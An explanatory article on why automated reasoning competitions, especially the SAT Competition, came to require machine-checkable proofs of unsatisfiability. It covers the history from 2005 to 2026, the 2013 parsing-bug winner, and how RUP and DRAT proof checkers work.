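# How automated reasoning competitions came to require checkable proofs of results

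## What do these competitions test, and why is "no solution exists" hard to check?

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to settle logical questions, such as whether a set of conditions can all hold at once or whether a statement follows from a list of axioms. Researchers compare their programs at yearly competitions, where organisers run every entry on the same problems under the same time limit. The organisers often do not know the answers to the harder problems, so they need a rule for when to believe a program's answer. Since 2014, the main track of the SAT Competition has accepted "no solution exists" only with a proof that a separate program can check (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019, *SAT Competition 2018*). Other competitions adopted weaker rules. People who evaluate AI systems must also decide when to believe an answer, often for claims where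 nobody knows what a proof would look like.

### Satisfiability and theorem proving

The SAT Competition takes its name from the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. A variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or", so one true literal is enough to make the clause hold. The input is a set of clauses that must all hold together. Take two variables, a and b, and three clauses:

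- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three clauses. Logicians call such an assignment a model of the formula, and they call a formula satisfiable if it has a model. Adding a fourth clause, "not a or not b", makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each clause now rules out a different one of the four possible assignments: "a or b" fails when both variables are false, "a or not b" when only b is true, "not a or b" when only a is true, and "not a or not b" when both are true. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of clauses is satisfiable.

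Many kinds of problems fit this form. To look for a fault in a chip design, engineers write clauses that describe the circuit and add clauses that require a wrong output. A satisfying assignment then identifies a bug and the input signals that trigger it, while "unsatisfiable" means that the circuit as described has no such bug. Heule (2016), in *Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, names Intel and Microsoft in connection with this kind of hardware and software verification. Mathematicians also use the solvers. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used one on a question of Paul Erdős, who asked whether an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s can keep every running sum between −2 and 2, even when one counts only every second term, or every third, or every d-th. No such sequence exists, and the machine-generated proof that Heule and colleagues' checker processed was 13 gigabytes. The problems at the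 2018 competition also included course timetables, a bell-ringing puzzle and small programs that do floating-point arithmetic.

First-order theorem provers work in a richer language, with objects, relations between objects, and the phrases "for every" and "there exists". A prover receives some axioms and a conjecture and has to show that the conjecture follows. For example, it can prove that the order of multiplication doesn't matter in a group (a set with a well-behaved multiplication) where every element is its own inverse. Many provers work by contradiction. They add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and try to show that the resulting set of formulas is unsatisfiable, much as in SAT. But the structures that might refute a conjecture can be infinite, and there is no finite list of cases to check. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine,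 for every conjecture, whether it follows from the axioms.

### What each answer leaves to inspect

Heule and colleagues give a small example with four variables and seven clauses. The solver outputs the word SATISFIABLE and the line "-1 2 4 0", which means that variable 1 is false and variables 2 and 4 are true (the zero only ends the line). Variable 3 is missing because either value works. Anyone can substitute these values into the seven clauses and confirm within a minute that each one holds. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the values or on the quality of its code.

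Their companion example has the same seven clauses plus an eighth that this assignment does not satisfy. This second formula is unsatisfiable, and a solver that gives only its verdict prints a single word. Checking that verdict by brute force requires trying all 16 assignments. A formula with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> assignments. For 300 variables, a modest size for a competition problem, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

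The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, whose problems use linear inequalities in place of clauses, explains how it checks answers at the head of one set of results, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026). When a solver answers "satisfiable", the organisers pass its model to a verifier program. When it answers "unsatisfiable", they check only whether another solver found a solution, and they warn readers that such an answer "is not reliable". They give the same warning about "optimum found", which poses the same difficulty because it means that no better solution exists.

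To make answers checkable, a competition can require solvers to output a certificate with each one. A certificate is data that lets a separate program confirm the answer without relying on the solver. The certificate for "satisfiable" is the assignment itself. For "unsatisfiable", it is a proof, a chain of easily checked steps that ends in a contradiction. The four clauses about a and b have a short proof that doesn't require listing all four assignments. The clauses "a or b" and "a or not b" imply that a is true, whatever b is, while "not a or b" and "not a or not b" imply that a is false, which is a contradiction.

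A system is sound if it never reports a false result as established. Soundness alone doesn't make a solver useful, since a solver that printed UNKNOWN for every input would be sound. The trusted base of a result is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. If a solver reports "unsatisfiable" without a certificate, the trusted base includes the whole solver, which has been tuned for speed with many interacting shortcuts. Heule points to documented bugs in SAT solvers and related tools. A certificate removes the solver from the trusted base, but the checker remains, along with the compiler that builds it and the machine that runs it. The translation of the original question into clauses also remains, because if an engineer has described the wrong circuit, even a correct proof will be about that circuit and not the intended one.

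### How long a proof can get

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. The question "is this formula satisfiable?" belongs to NP, while "is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to coNP, the class where every "no" has such a certificate.

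A "yes" to the coNP question needs a proof, which can be checked quickly relative to its length. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow required this in their 1979 definition of a proof system: a program must be able to check any proof in time polynomial in its size. The difficulty is that the proof itself may be very long. As *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) states their result, a system that has a polynomially long proof for every true statement of propositional logic exists if and only if NP equals coNP. The result also covers unsatisfiability, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is always true. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ. If P equalled NP, meaning that every solution that is quick to check is also quick to find, the classes would coincide and short proofs would always exist. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already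 cracked math secrets*, reported in late November 2026 that this question was still publicly open, after a year in which AI had settled many others.

For some proof systems, certain formulas are already known to have no short proofs. One such system is resolution, in which each step merges two clauses and drops a variable on which they disagree, as in the proof about a and b. According to *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019), researchers have been finding formulas whose shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long since Armin Haken's work of 1985. The classic example is a set of clauses encoding the claim that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, one to a hole. This is obviously impossible, yet the length of any resolution proof of that fact grows exponentially with n. Adding more pigeons does not help much. Raz, in *P ≠ NP,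 Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, describes a lower bound of the order of 2 to the power n<sup>1/3</sup> that holds for any number of them. Stronger proof systems have short proofs for the pigeon formulas. The length of a certificate therefore depends on the proof system as well as on the formula, so organisers who prescribe a format also determine which arguments are short enough for a solver to write down.

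How long it takes to find an answer is a separate question, and the theory on it changed in October 2026. Many results in the field had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three literals per clause) takes time exponential in the number of variables. Two papers refuted it with slightly faster algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, which still rules out running times of the form 2 to the power n<sup>1−ε</sup> for any fixed ε above zero. Solver developers can ignore the new algorithms for now because, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this design gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, which is too many for anyone to ever write down such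 a formula.

### The competitions and how they run

Nearly every kind of solver has its own competition.

- The SAT Competition, which started in 2002, tests SAT solvers on sets of clauses.
- CASC, the CADE ATP System Competition, is for first-order and higher-order theorem provers. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, counts the July 2026 event as the thirty-first, with 23 systems.
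- SMT-COMP, whose current rules are by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, covers formulas that combine propositional logic with theories of numbers, arrays and other data.
- SV-COMP gives software verifiers a program and a property, for instance that the program never reads memory it has already released. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report 36,402 tasks in the language C, some of them from Linux device drivers.
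- The Pseudo-Boolean Competition asks for a solution, or for the best solution, to linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1.
- VNN-COMP is about neural networks. A typical question in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, is whether an image classifier keeps its verdict under every small change to a given picture.

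The procedure is much the same everywhere. Entrants submit a program by a deadline, and the organisers run it on one problem after another, without human help and with limits on time and memory. The 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allow a Main track solver 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes per problem, and provide for 300 to 600 problems. A solver may print SATISFIABLE with an assignment, UNSATISFIABLE with a proof, or UNKNOWN. The winner that July solved 276 problems, according to the research group SAtRes in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), so many formulas can be solved even though the theoretical worst cases are very hard. Running a competition can take a lot of computing. The 2025 edition of SMT-COMP used 9.98 years of processor time, according to Winterer and colleagues.

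### What a false answer earns

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, short for "penalised average runtime". A solver's score on each problem is the number of seconds it took to settle it, or twice the time limit if it failed to. Some editions add these scores up and others average them, and the lowest result wins. Both methods give the same ranking as long as all solvers face the same problems.

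Suppose that two invented solvers, A and B, meet three problems under the 5,000-second limit, and that the organisers ask for no proofs.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | PAR-2 (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 100 s | 2,000 s | no answer (10,000) | 12,100 |
| Solver B | 400 s | 3,000 s | no answer (10,000) | 13,400 |
| Solver B with a bug | 400 s | 3,000 s | "unsatisfiable" after 1 s | 3,401 |

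B is slower than A on the problems that both can solve, so it should lose. Suppose B has a bug that misreads a clause of problem 3 and turns the formula into a contradiction. B prints "unsatisfiable" after one second, its score drops by 9,999, and it wins easily. Even if A solved the first two problems in no time at all, its score would drop by only 2,100, which would not make up the difference.

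B's developers may not have cheated or even noticed the problem. A bug that produces quick answers can look like progress to anyone tuning a program to improve its score, and in 2013 a solver with a parsing bug of roughly this kind won a track of the SAT Competition. B would have earned nothing for a false "satisfiable", because checking its assignment against the formula would have exposed the error.

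The SAT Competition disqualifies a solver for a single wrong answer, and the PB Competition (2026) removes it from the ranking of the category concerned. But without a proof to examine, organisers can expose a false "unsatisfiable" only if someone produces a satisfying assignment, and in practice another entrant's solver has to find it. This works well on easy problems, but when every other solver fails, B's answer stands and is worth the most, because each rival has taken the full 10,000. Problem 3 might even be unsatisfiable, in which case B gave the right answer because of a bug, and the organisers could not distinguish that from a sound result on a problem no other solver could solve.

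## How did the SAT Competition come to require proofs?

For its first decade, the SAT Competition accepted a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" unless something contradicted it. According to Le Berre and Simon's *The SAT 2005 Competition* (2005), the organisers knew the answers to that year's random formulas in advance, so a wrong answer on one of those would have shown up at once. For the other formulas, they relied on rival solvers to contradict a wrong answer, and they acknowledged that this check was weak. The SAT Competition's *SAT 2007 Competition AIG special track* (2007), which gives the results of a side event for formulas written as circuits, carries almost the same warning that the Pseudo-Boolean Competition still prints.

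### Voluntary proofs, 2005 to 2011

Allen Van Gelder, one of the judges in 2005, wrote a proof format and a checker for a special track in which solvers had to justify their refutations. In *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, he later called it the first known attempt to have SAT solvers produce proofs for a verifier written by someone else. He wanted the verifier to be very simple, using a fixed number of registers as working memory however long the proof, so that a person could read the program and be satisfied that it was right. A resolution proof allows this if each line states the new clause and names the two clauses it came from, because the verifier can then check each line separately.

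Only two solvers entered, zchaff and ttsp, and just 21 formulas were refuted by both. In Le Berre and Simon's figures for these 21, writing proofs slowed zchaff by 13% to 49% on all but two, which it finished in under a tenth of a second. ttsp slowed down far more. It refuted one formula with 90 variables and 240 clauses in 1.23 seconds without writing a proof, but took 162 seconds with one. zchaff also had trouble with a set of hardware verification problems from IBM that the organisers described as easy. It refuted one of them in 0.32 seconds without writing a proof, but needed 36 seconds with one, and the proof's listed size is about 711 megabytes.

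Van Gelder later traced the long proofs to a flaw in zchaff. When a solver of this type reaches a dead end, it has a conflict graph, which records which clauses forced which values. In bad cases, zchaff's method for turning this graph into resolution steps could produce exponentially many steps relative to the graph's size. Fixing the flaw made some proofs thousands of times shorter. The 2005 results had therefore made proofs look much less practical than they were.

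For the 2007 competition, Van Gelder introduced a second format, called RUP for "reverse unit propagation", and six solvers took part, as the SAT Competition (2007) announced. In RUP, a solver writes down only the clauses it has learned, and the checker must work out why each one follows. The idea goes back to work by Goldberg and Novikov in 2003. Van Gelder did not think a RUP checker could ever be simple enough to trust, so he treated the format as an intermediate step and wrote a tool that expanded RUP proofs into full resolution proofs. Overall, his tool ran 20 times slower than an existing checker that received from the solver the information that RUP leaves out.

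Proofs were still optional four years later. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) required none in the main track. A solver that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" faced disqualification only if the formula was "already known to be satisfiable". Van Gelder's certified track ran alongside as an experiment, with no prizes or official ranking. Developers who added proof output in those years did extra work and slowed their solvers, and they could not win anything for it.

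### Evidence that solvers were wrong

The case for proofs got stronger as people began to look for bugs systematically. Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere used fuzz testing, which runs a program on many random inputs to find ones that make it fail. Paxian and Biere (2026) describe the aim for SAT solvers as generating formulas that expose inconsistencies. Small formulas can be tested this way without proofs, because several solvers can finish them and any disagreement means that at least one solver is wrong.

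Their 2009 study covered SMT solvers, which compete at SMT-COMP. Barrett (2009), in *New SMT debugging tools available*, told other developers on a mailing list that the two had found "an impressive number of bugs", and that many in the field had vowed never to release a new version without running the tools first. Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, then tested SAT and QBF solvers. QBF extends propositional logic with "for every" and "there exists". They found crashes, invalid satisfying assignments and incorrect verdicts.

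Contradictory results also appeared at the Hardware Model Checking Competition, where programs decide whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. Wetzler (2013), in *Mechanically-Verified Validation of Satisfiability Solvers*, notes that the 2011 and 2012 winners contradicted each other, so at least one had reported something false. Nathan Wetzler, a doctoral student in Texas, had helped write the checker that the SAT Competition adopted in 2013, so he had a stake in proof checking, but his argument for it is good. Proving a solver itself correct means verifying every important search technique in it, one solver at a time, with more verification whenever somebody improves the solver. A proof checker uses few techniques, and a single checker can serve many solvers.

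Even a solver with correct source code can give wrong answers. The SAT Competition (2013) warned entrants that GCC 4.5.2, the newest version of the compiler on its computing cluster, could miscompile MiniSat, a small open-source solver, and programs derived from it, so that they reported "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable formulas. The organisers installed a newer compiler. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on rival solvers to check an answer. As late as 2018, Heule and colleagues complained that the vast majority of solvers were built on top of MiniSat, and solvers that share so much code may well make the same mistake on the same formula.

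### The 2013 rule and the ten-line format

Proofs became compulsory in part of the competition in 2013. The organisers divided the problems into application, hard-combinatorial and random formulas. The SAT Competition's *Description of the Tracks* (2013) lists three tracks in each class for solvers running on a single core: one for satisfiable formulas, one for unsatisfiable formulas and one for a mix of both. Only the unsatisfiable tracks required proofs. In the mixed tracks, a solver could still print "unsatisfiable" without giving a proof.

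The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) lists three accepted proof formats. TraceCheck, by Biere, was for resolution proofs. DRUP, by Marijn Heule and Wetzler, was RUP with extra lines marking the clauses the checker could discard. BDRUP was for solvers that work through a tree of cases, and its proofs could be converted to DRUP. In *Certified UNSAT* (2014), the organisers reported that every participant had picked a format based on RUP.

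The organisers' own small example makes the choice easy to understand. It has eight clauses over four variables. The resolution proof takes twelve lines, eight to number the original clauses and four for the new ones, each followed by the numbers of the clauses needed to derive it. In RUP the same argument takes four lines:

- variable 1 or variable 2
- variable 1
- variable 2
- the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy

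Most leading solvers learn a new clause each time they reach a dead end, and the list of these clauses, in the order learned, is already a RUP proof. So a developer only has to print each clause as the solver stores it. The organisers estimated the change at "typically only 10 lines of code" and provided a patch for MiniSat.

Resolution proofs require much more, because the solver has to track where every clause came from. Modern solvers also shorten the clauses they learn, which Heule and Biere, in *Satisfiability Solvers*, give as an example of a technique that takes several modifications to express in resolution steps. The organisers also expected some proof files to exceed the 100 gigabytes of disk space they had set aside.

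A RUP checker has to reconstruct the reasons that the solver left out, and the organisers warned that it might run out of time. But RUP moves the hard work from dozens of solver developers, who gain little from doing it, to the few people who write the checker. Heule and Wetzler had also made that checker fast. In Wetzler's tests, it took about as long to check a proof as the solver Glucose took to find it.

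RUP had been available since 2007, so an easy format was not enough by itself to make proof logging widespread. In 2013 medals depended on proofs for the first time, but the deletion lines and the faster checker arrived the same year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Heule and Biere credit the rule, writing that proof logging became widespread in leading solvers after the 2013 competition made proofs mandatory in its unsatisfiability tracks. They add that about half of the solvers in recent competitions could produce clausal proofs, while very few could produce resolution proofs.

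Participation was modest at first. According to the SAT Competition's *Winners per category*, the certified track for application problems had 11 entries and the hard-combinatorial one had 9, compared with 29 and 35 in the matching mixed tracks. The certified random track had only two entries, by Donald Knuth and by Heule himself, one fewer than a gold medal required. Some solvers did much worse when they had to write proofs. Lingeling won the mixed application track but refuted only 48 of 150 formulas in the certified one, where Glucose refuted 94.

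### The winner with the parsing bug

BreakIDGlucose, by Jo Devriendt and Bart Bogaerts, won the mixed track for hard-combinatorial problems. It detects symmetries in a problem, adds clauses that exclude the redundant cases and passes the resulting formula to Glucose. In the pigeon problem, for example, all pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver that has ruled out one arrangement need not check the same arrangement with two pigeons swapped.

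BreakIDGlucose and gluebit_clasp each solved 208 of the 300 formulas, and Glucose came third with 202. Running time broke the tie, and BreakIDGlucose was ahead by about 20 minutes out of 182 hours.

After the competition, the winner, BreakIDGlucose, was found to have a bug in the code that reads the input. According to Heule and colleagues, the bug made the solver immediately report "unsatisfiable" on eight hard formulas that the corrected version could not solve. If all eight were in this track, its score without them would have been 200, which is third place.

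*SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013), the organisers' presentation of the results on 14 July 2013, lists eight formulas named after the cipher arcfour as an example of the errors that the new certified tracks should prevent. Each is marked "UNSAT due to a bug", with running times between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds, and no other solver had refuted any of them. The presentation does not name the solver responsible, but the number of formulas and the speed of the answers fit BreakIDGlucose, which it announces as a winner. The organisers may have seen the eight answers before they gave out the medals.

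In any case, the rules gave no reason to disqualify the solver. Nobody had found a satisfying assignment for any of the eight formulas, and Heule and colleagues state that it "did not produce a wrong answer during the competition". One version of another solver, Riss3g, solved 200 formulas in the same track but was disqualified for a wrong answer. The version that wrote proofs won the certified hard-combinatorial track.

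A proof requirement would very probably have caught the parsing bug. The checker reads the original formula independently, so it rejects a refutation if a misread clause led to a step that does not follow from the actual clauses. But BreakIDGlucose could not easily have met such a requirement, because it used symmetry breaking, which Heule and Biere described as hard to express in the existing proof formats.

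Researchers later used the medal as scientific evidence. Devriendt, Bogaerts and Bruynooghe (2014), in *BreakIDGlucose*, wrote that the first place "shows the potential" of the kind of symmetry they exploited, and Bogaerts (2015), in *Symmetry in SAT (and ASP and CP)*, still listed the gold medal. A 20-minute lead that depended on eight accidental answers is very little evidence for the method, though the method may well be good. Bogaerts also reports that a second version came tenth of 28 in the SAT Race of 2015, the best result of any Glucose variant.

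### From one set of tracks to the whole Main track

In 2014 the organisers replaced the three formats with DRAT, although the entry requirements still mentioned TraceCheck as an alternative. Every RUP or DRUP proof is a valid DRAT proof, and DRAT can also express some techniques that RUP cannot, such as extended resolution. The organisers counted a formula as refuted only if their checker, DRAT-trim, accepted the proof.

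In 2014, the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* demanded proofs only from solvers entering "pure UNSAT tracks". Developers could turn on proof output for those tracks alone without it counting as a separate solver. These rules don't support Heule and colleagues' statement that proofs have been mandatory for the main tracks since 2014. In a later version of the competition's *Certified UNSAT*, the organisers refer back to the 2014 competition and announce that "this year" all participants in the Main track must provide certificates. The announcement most likely dates from 2016, since a different team ran a SAT Race in place of the competition in 2015. The rule was certainly in force by 2018.

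The organisers dropped support for resolution proofs because no participant in recent years had shown any interest in them. Clausal proofs could also be very large, and a few runs in 2014 had produced more than 100 gigabytes, so the organisers added a binary version of DRAT that takes up about a third of the space. The SAT Competition (2020) still used the 2014 format with this addition.

| Edition | Who had to supply proofs of "unsatisfiable" | What a rejected proof cost |
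|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Entrants to a special track (2 solvers) | Nothing in the main competition |
| 2007 | Entrants to a special track (6 solvers) | Nothing in the main competition |
| 2011 | Entrants to an experimental track without prizes | Nothing in the main competition |
| 2013 | Entrants to the certified tracks, in one of three formats | The formula |
| 2014 | Entrants to the certified tracks, in DRAT | The formula |
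| 2016 (probably) | Everyone in the Main track | |
| 2018 | Everyone in the Main track | The formula |
| 2026 | Everyone in the Main track | Disqualification |

The penalty for a failed proof changed later than the requirement to supply one. In 2014 the organisers stated that a rejected proof would not disqualify a solver. In 2018 they gave the checking tools 20,000 seconds per proof, four times as long as the solver had, and treated the formula as unsolved if the proof did not pass. They still disqualified a solver for wrongly answering "unsatisfiable" only when another solver had shown the formula to be satisfiable.

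These rules removed the reward for a false "unsatisfiable" but hardly punished it. In 2018, a solver that printed UNKNOWN for a formula scored 10,000 seconds on it. A solver that printed "unsatisfiable" with an invalid proof got the same score, and it risked disqualification only if a rival found a satisfying assignment. On a formula that no rival could solve, a bug like the one in BreakIDGlucose would have left the solver no better or worse off than printing UNKNOWN.

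By 2026 such a bug could get a solver disqualified. Under the SAT Competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong certificate counts the same as a wrong answer, and the organisers disqualify a solver if the checker finds one of its proofs incorrect, even if the formula really is unsatisfiable and the only fault is in the code that writes the proof. Teams now choose the proof checker when they register, so they can test their solver against it beforehand. The rule mentions only proofs that the checker finds incorrect, so a solver is presumably not disqualified if its proof is merely too long to check in time. A Main track solver can also now be disqualified for a bad "unsatisfiable" answer even if no other solver has found a satisfying assignment.

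## How does a program check a proof that no solution exists?

A solver can now lose its place in the Main track if the checker rejects a proof, so developers need to know exactly what the checker accepts. In the formats that grew out of RUP, a proof is a list of clauses ending with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The checker adds each clause to the formula only if it passes a test guaranteeing that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. If the empty clause passes, the resulting formula has no satisfying assignment, so the original formula had none either.

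### Unit propagation and the RUP test

The test relies on a procedure called unit propagation. A clause is a unit clause when the values assigned so far make all its literals false except one, whose variable has no value yet. That literal must be true for the clause to hold, so the program sets it to true. This may turn other clauses into unit clauses, so the program repeats the step, without guessing any values, until it runs out of unit clauses or finds a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false.

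The SAT Competition's small example, with its four-line RUP proof, shows how this works. A minus sign marks a negated variable, and the labels C1 to C8 keep clauses and variables apart:

- C1: (1 2 -3)
- C2: (-1 -2 3)
- C3: (2 3 -4)
- C4: (-2 -3 4)
- C5: (1 3 4)
- C6: (-1 -3 -4)
- C7: (-1 2 4)
- C8: (1 -2 -4)

Each clause rules out two of the 16 possible assignments, and no two clauses rule out the same one. Together they rule out all 16, and dropping any clause would make the formula satisfiable.

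A modern SAT solver alternates between guessing a variable's value and unit propagation. Suppose it first guesses that variable 1 is false. This forces no other values, because C1, C5 and C8 still have two open literals each. It then guesses that variable 2 is false. C1 forces variable 3 to be false and C5 forces variable 4 to be true, which makes every literal in C3 false. The solver traces this conflict back, finds that variables 1 and 2 cannot both be false, and stores the clause (1 2) so that it won't try that combination again. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

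To test a clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP), the checker sets all of the clause's literals to false and runs unit propagation on the formula. The clause passes if this leads to a conflict. For (1 2), the checker sets variables 1 and 2 to false and reaches the same conflict as the solver. Learned clauses generally pass because each one excludes a combination of values that led to a conflict. Making the clause false restores those values, so propagation leads to a conflict again. A solver's list of learned clauses can therefore serve as a proof without any explanations. According to *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025), almost all clauses that the widely used solver CaDiCaL produces with its standard settings pass the RUP test.

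A clause that passes the check follows logically from the formula. If making the clause false leads to a conflict, no satisfying assignment makes it false, so adding it excludes no solutions.

A CDCL solver that always guesses "false", starting with the lowest-numbered free variable, learns exactly the four clauses of the competition's RUP proof. The checker confirms them like this:

| New clause | The checker assumes | Unit propagation | Conflict |
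|---|---|---|---|
| C9: (1 2) | 1 and 2 are false | C1 makes 3 false, C5 makes 4 true | C3 |
| C10: (1) | 1 is false | C9 makes 2 true, C8 makes 4 false, C5 makes 3 true | C4 |
| C11: (2) | 2 is false | C10 makes 1 true, C7 makes 4 true, C6 makes 3 false | C3 |
| Empty clause | nothing | C10 makes 1 true, C11 makes 2 true, C2 makes 3 true, C4 makes 4 true | C6 |

The order of the clauses matters because each check may use the clauses above it. The checker would reject a proof containing only the empty clause, because all eight original clauses have three literals and, without any assumptions, there is no unit clause to start from.

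### Clauses that need the RAT test

A clause can follow from the formula and still fail the RUP test. Suppose a proof starts with (1) and leaves out (1 2). The checker sets variable 1 to false, which satisfies C2, C6 and C7 and leaves C1, C5 and C8 with two open literals each. C3 and C4 don't contain variable 1. There is no unit clause, so propagation stops without a conflict and (1) fails the test.

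DRAT offers a second test for such cases, called resolution asymmetric tautology or RAT. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, defines it in terms of one literal of the new clause, the pivot, which by convention is the first one written. The checker finds every clause that contains the opposite of the pivot. It merges the new clause with each of these in a resolution step, which removes the pivot and its opposite, and runs the RUP test on the result, called the resolvent. The new clause passes if every resolvent does. For (1), the opposite literal is -1, which occurs in three clauses:

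- Merging with C2, (-1 -2 3), gives (-2 3). The checker sets 2 to true and 3 to false. C2 then makes 1 false, C5 makes 4 true, and C8 is in conflict.
- Merging with C6, (-1 -3 -4), gives (-3 -4). The checker sets 3 and 4 to true. C6 makes 1 false, C1 makes 2 true, and C8 is in conflict.
- Merging with C7, (-1 2 4), gives (2 4). The checker sets 2 and 4 to false. C7 makes 1 false, C5 makes 3 true, and C1 is in conflict.

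All three resolvents pass, so the checker accepts (1). The clause (2) and the empty clause then pass the RUP test as in the table, and the proof is one clause shorter.

This is safe for any formula that contains these three clauses with -1, provided that (1) has passed the RAT test. Take an assignment that satisfies the formula. If variable 1 is true in it, the new clause already holds. If variable 1 is false, change it to true. Only clauses that contain -1 can become false as a result. But the resolvents passed the RUP test, so they follow from the formula and the original assignment satisfies them. Since (-2 3) holds, C2 still has a true literal after the change, and the same reasoning applies to C6 and C7. *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs* (Biere, 2022) traces the argument to an older simplification technique that removes "blocked" clauses, whose resolvents are all trivially true. RAT requires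 only that the resolvents pass the RUP test.

A RAT clause can exclude some solutions as long as at least one survives. The eight-clause formula has no solutions, so illustrating this takes a satisfiable formula. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler give one in *Verifying Refutations with Extended Resolution*, with the clauses "a or b", "b or c" and "not b or not c". They add the clause "not a or c". It does not follow from the other three, because it is false when a and b are true and c is false, while they are all true. But it passes the RAT test with "not a" as the pivot, because only "a or b" contains a, and the resolvent, "b or c", is already in the formula. Changing a to false in the excluded solution gives a solution that satisfies all four clauses. Two of the three original solutions remain. Keeping at least one solution, if any exist, is enough for a proof of unsatisfiability, which only has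 to show that the original formula has none.

Solvers need RAT mainly for techniques that introduce new variables. In extended resolution, a solver may define a new variable x as "a and b" by adding three clauses. These can't follow from a formula that doesn't mention x, so they fail the RUP test, but they pass the RAT test with x or its negation as the pivot. Bounded variable addition uses a new variable to make the formula smaller. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler's example has six clauses, which pair each of a and b with each of c, d and e:

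- a or c, a or d, a or e
- b or c, b or d, b or e

The solver replaces them with five:

- a or x, b or x
- not x or c, not x or d, not x or e

The first two clauses pass the RAT test on x because no clause contains "not x" yet. The clause "not x or c" passes because its resolvents with these two, "a or c" and "b or c", are among the original six clauses. The solver deletes those six only after adding all five new ones. The reduction in clauses is greater for larger groups.

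New variables also allow polynomial-length proofs of the pigeon formulas, whose resolution proofs are all exponentially long. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler reduce the problem of n pigeons in n − 1 holes to the same problem with one pigeon and one hole fewer. They remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's hole. New variables describe the resulting arrangement. Their definitions pass the RAT test, and the clauses of the smaller problem then pass the RUP test. After n − 1 rounds, one pigeon is left without a hole.

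DRAT covers some techniques better than others. Symmetry breaking, the method behind the disputed 2013 medal, also adds clauses that do not follow from the formula. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, in *Expressing Symmetry Breaking in DRAT Proofs*, showed how to justify some of these clauses in DRAT, but their method works only for simple symmetries, such as swapping two variables. According to Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation*, the known methods already fail for a rotation that sends x to y, y to z and z to x, because one cannot know in advance whether to apply the rotation once or twice to reach the smallest equivalent assignment. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, write that a DRAT proof can justify breaking one symmetry, but that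 nobody knows how to justify breaking the rest, or whether DRAT allows it.

### Deletion and backward checking

Solvers discard many of the clauses they learn, because a long list slows down propagation. A plain RUP proof doesn't record these deletions, so the checker must keep every clause until the end. DRUP and DRAT add deletion lines, which start with the letter d. In the competition's DRUP version of the example, the line after (1 2) deletes C1, (1 2 -3), which is no longer needed because any assignment that satisfies (1 2) also satisfies C1.

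According to Iser and Schreiber, the time to check a RUP proof can grow with the square of its length. With deletion lines, it grows with the length multiplied by the size of the largest set of clauses the solver held at once. The checker also never has to store more clauses than that, so if the solver's clauses fit in memory, the checker's do too. The checker doesn't have to test deletions, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

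DRAT-trim, the competition's long-standing checker, saves more time by working through the proof backwards. Goldberg and Novikov had suggested this method, but Heule, Hunt and Wetzler wrote in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs* that they knew of no available program that used it. They built DRUP-trim, the forerunner of DRAT-trim, to do so.

The checker makes two passes. In the first, it reads the proof from the start, adding and deleting clauses as instructed and recording which values unit propagation forces, but it does not test any clause. This pass ends when propagation reaches a conflict. The checker marks the clauses that took part in the conflict, then works backwards from there in the second pass. At each marked clause, it runs the RUP or RAT test and marks the clauses the test used. It skips unmarked clauses because nothing later in the proof depends on them.

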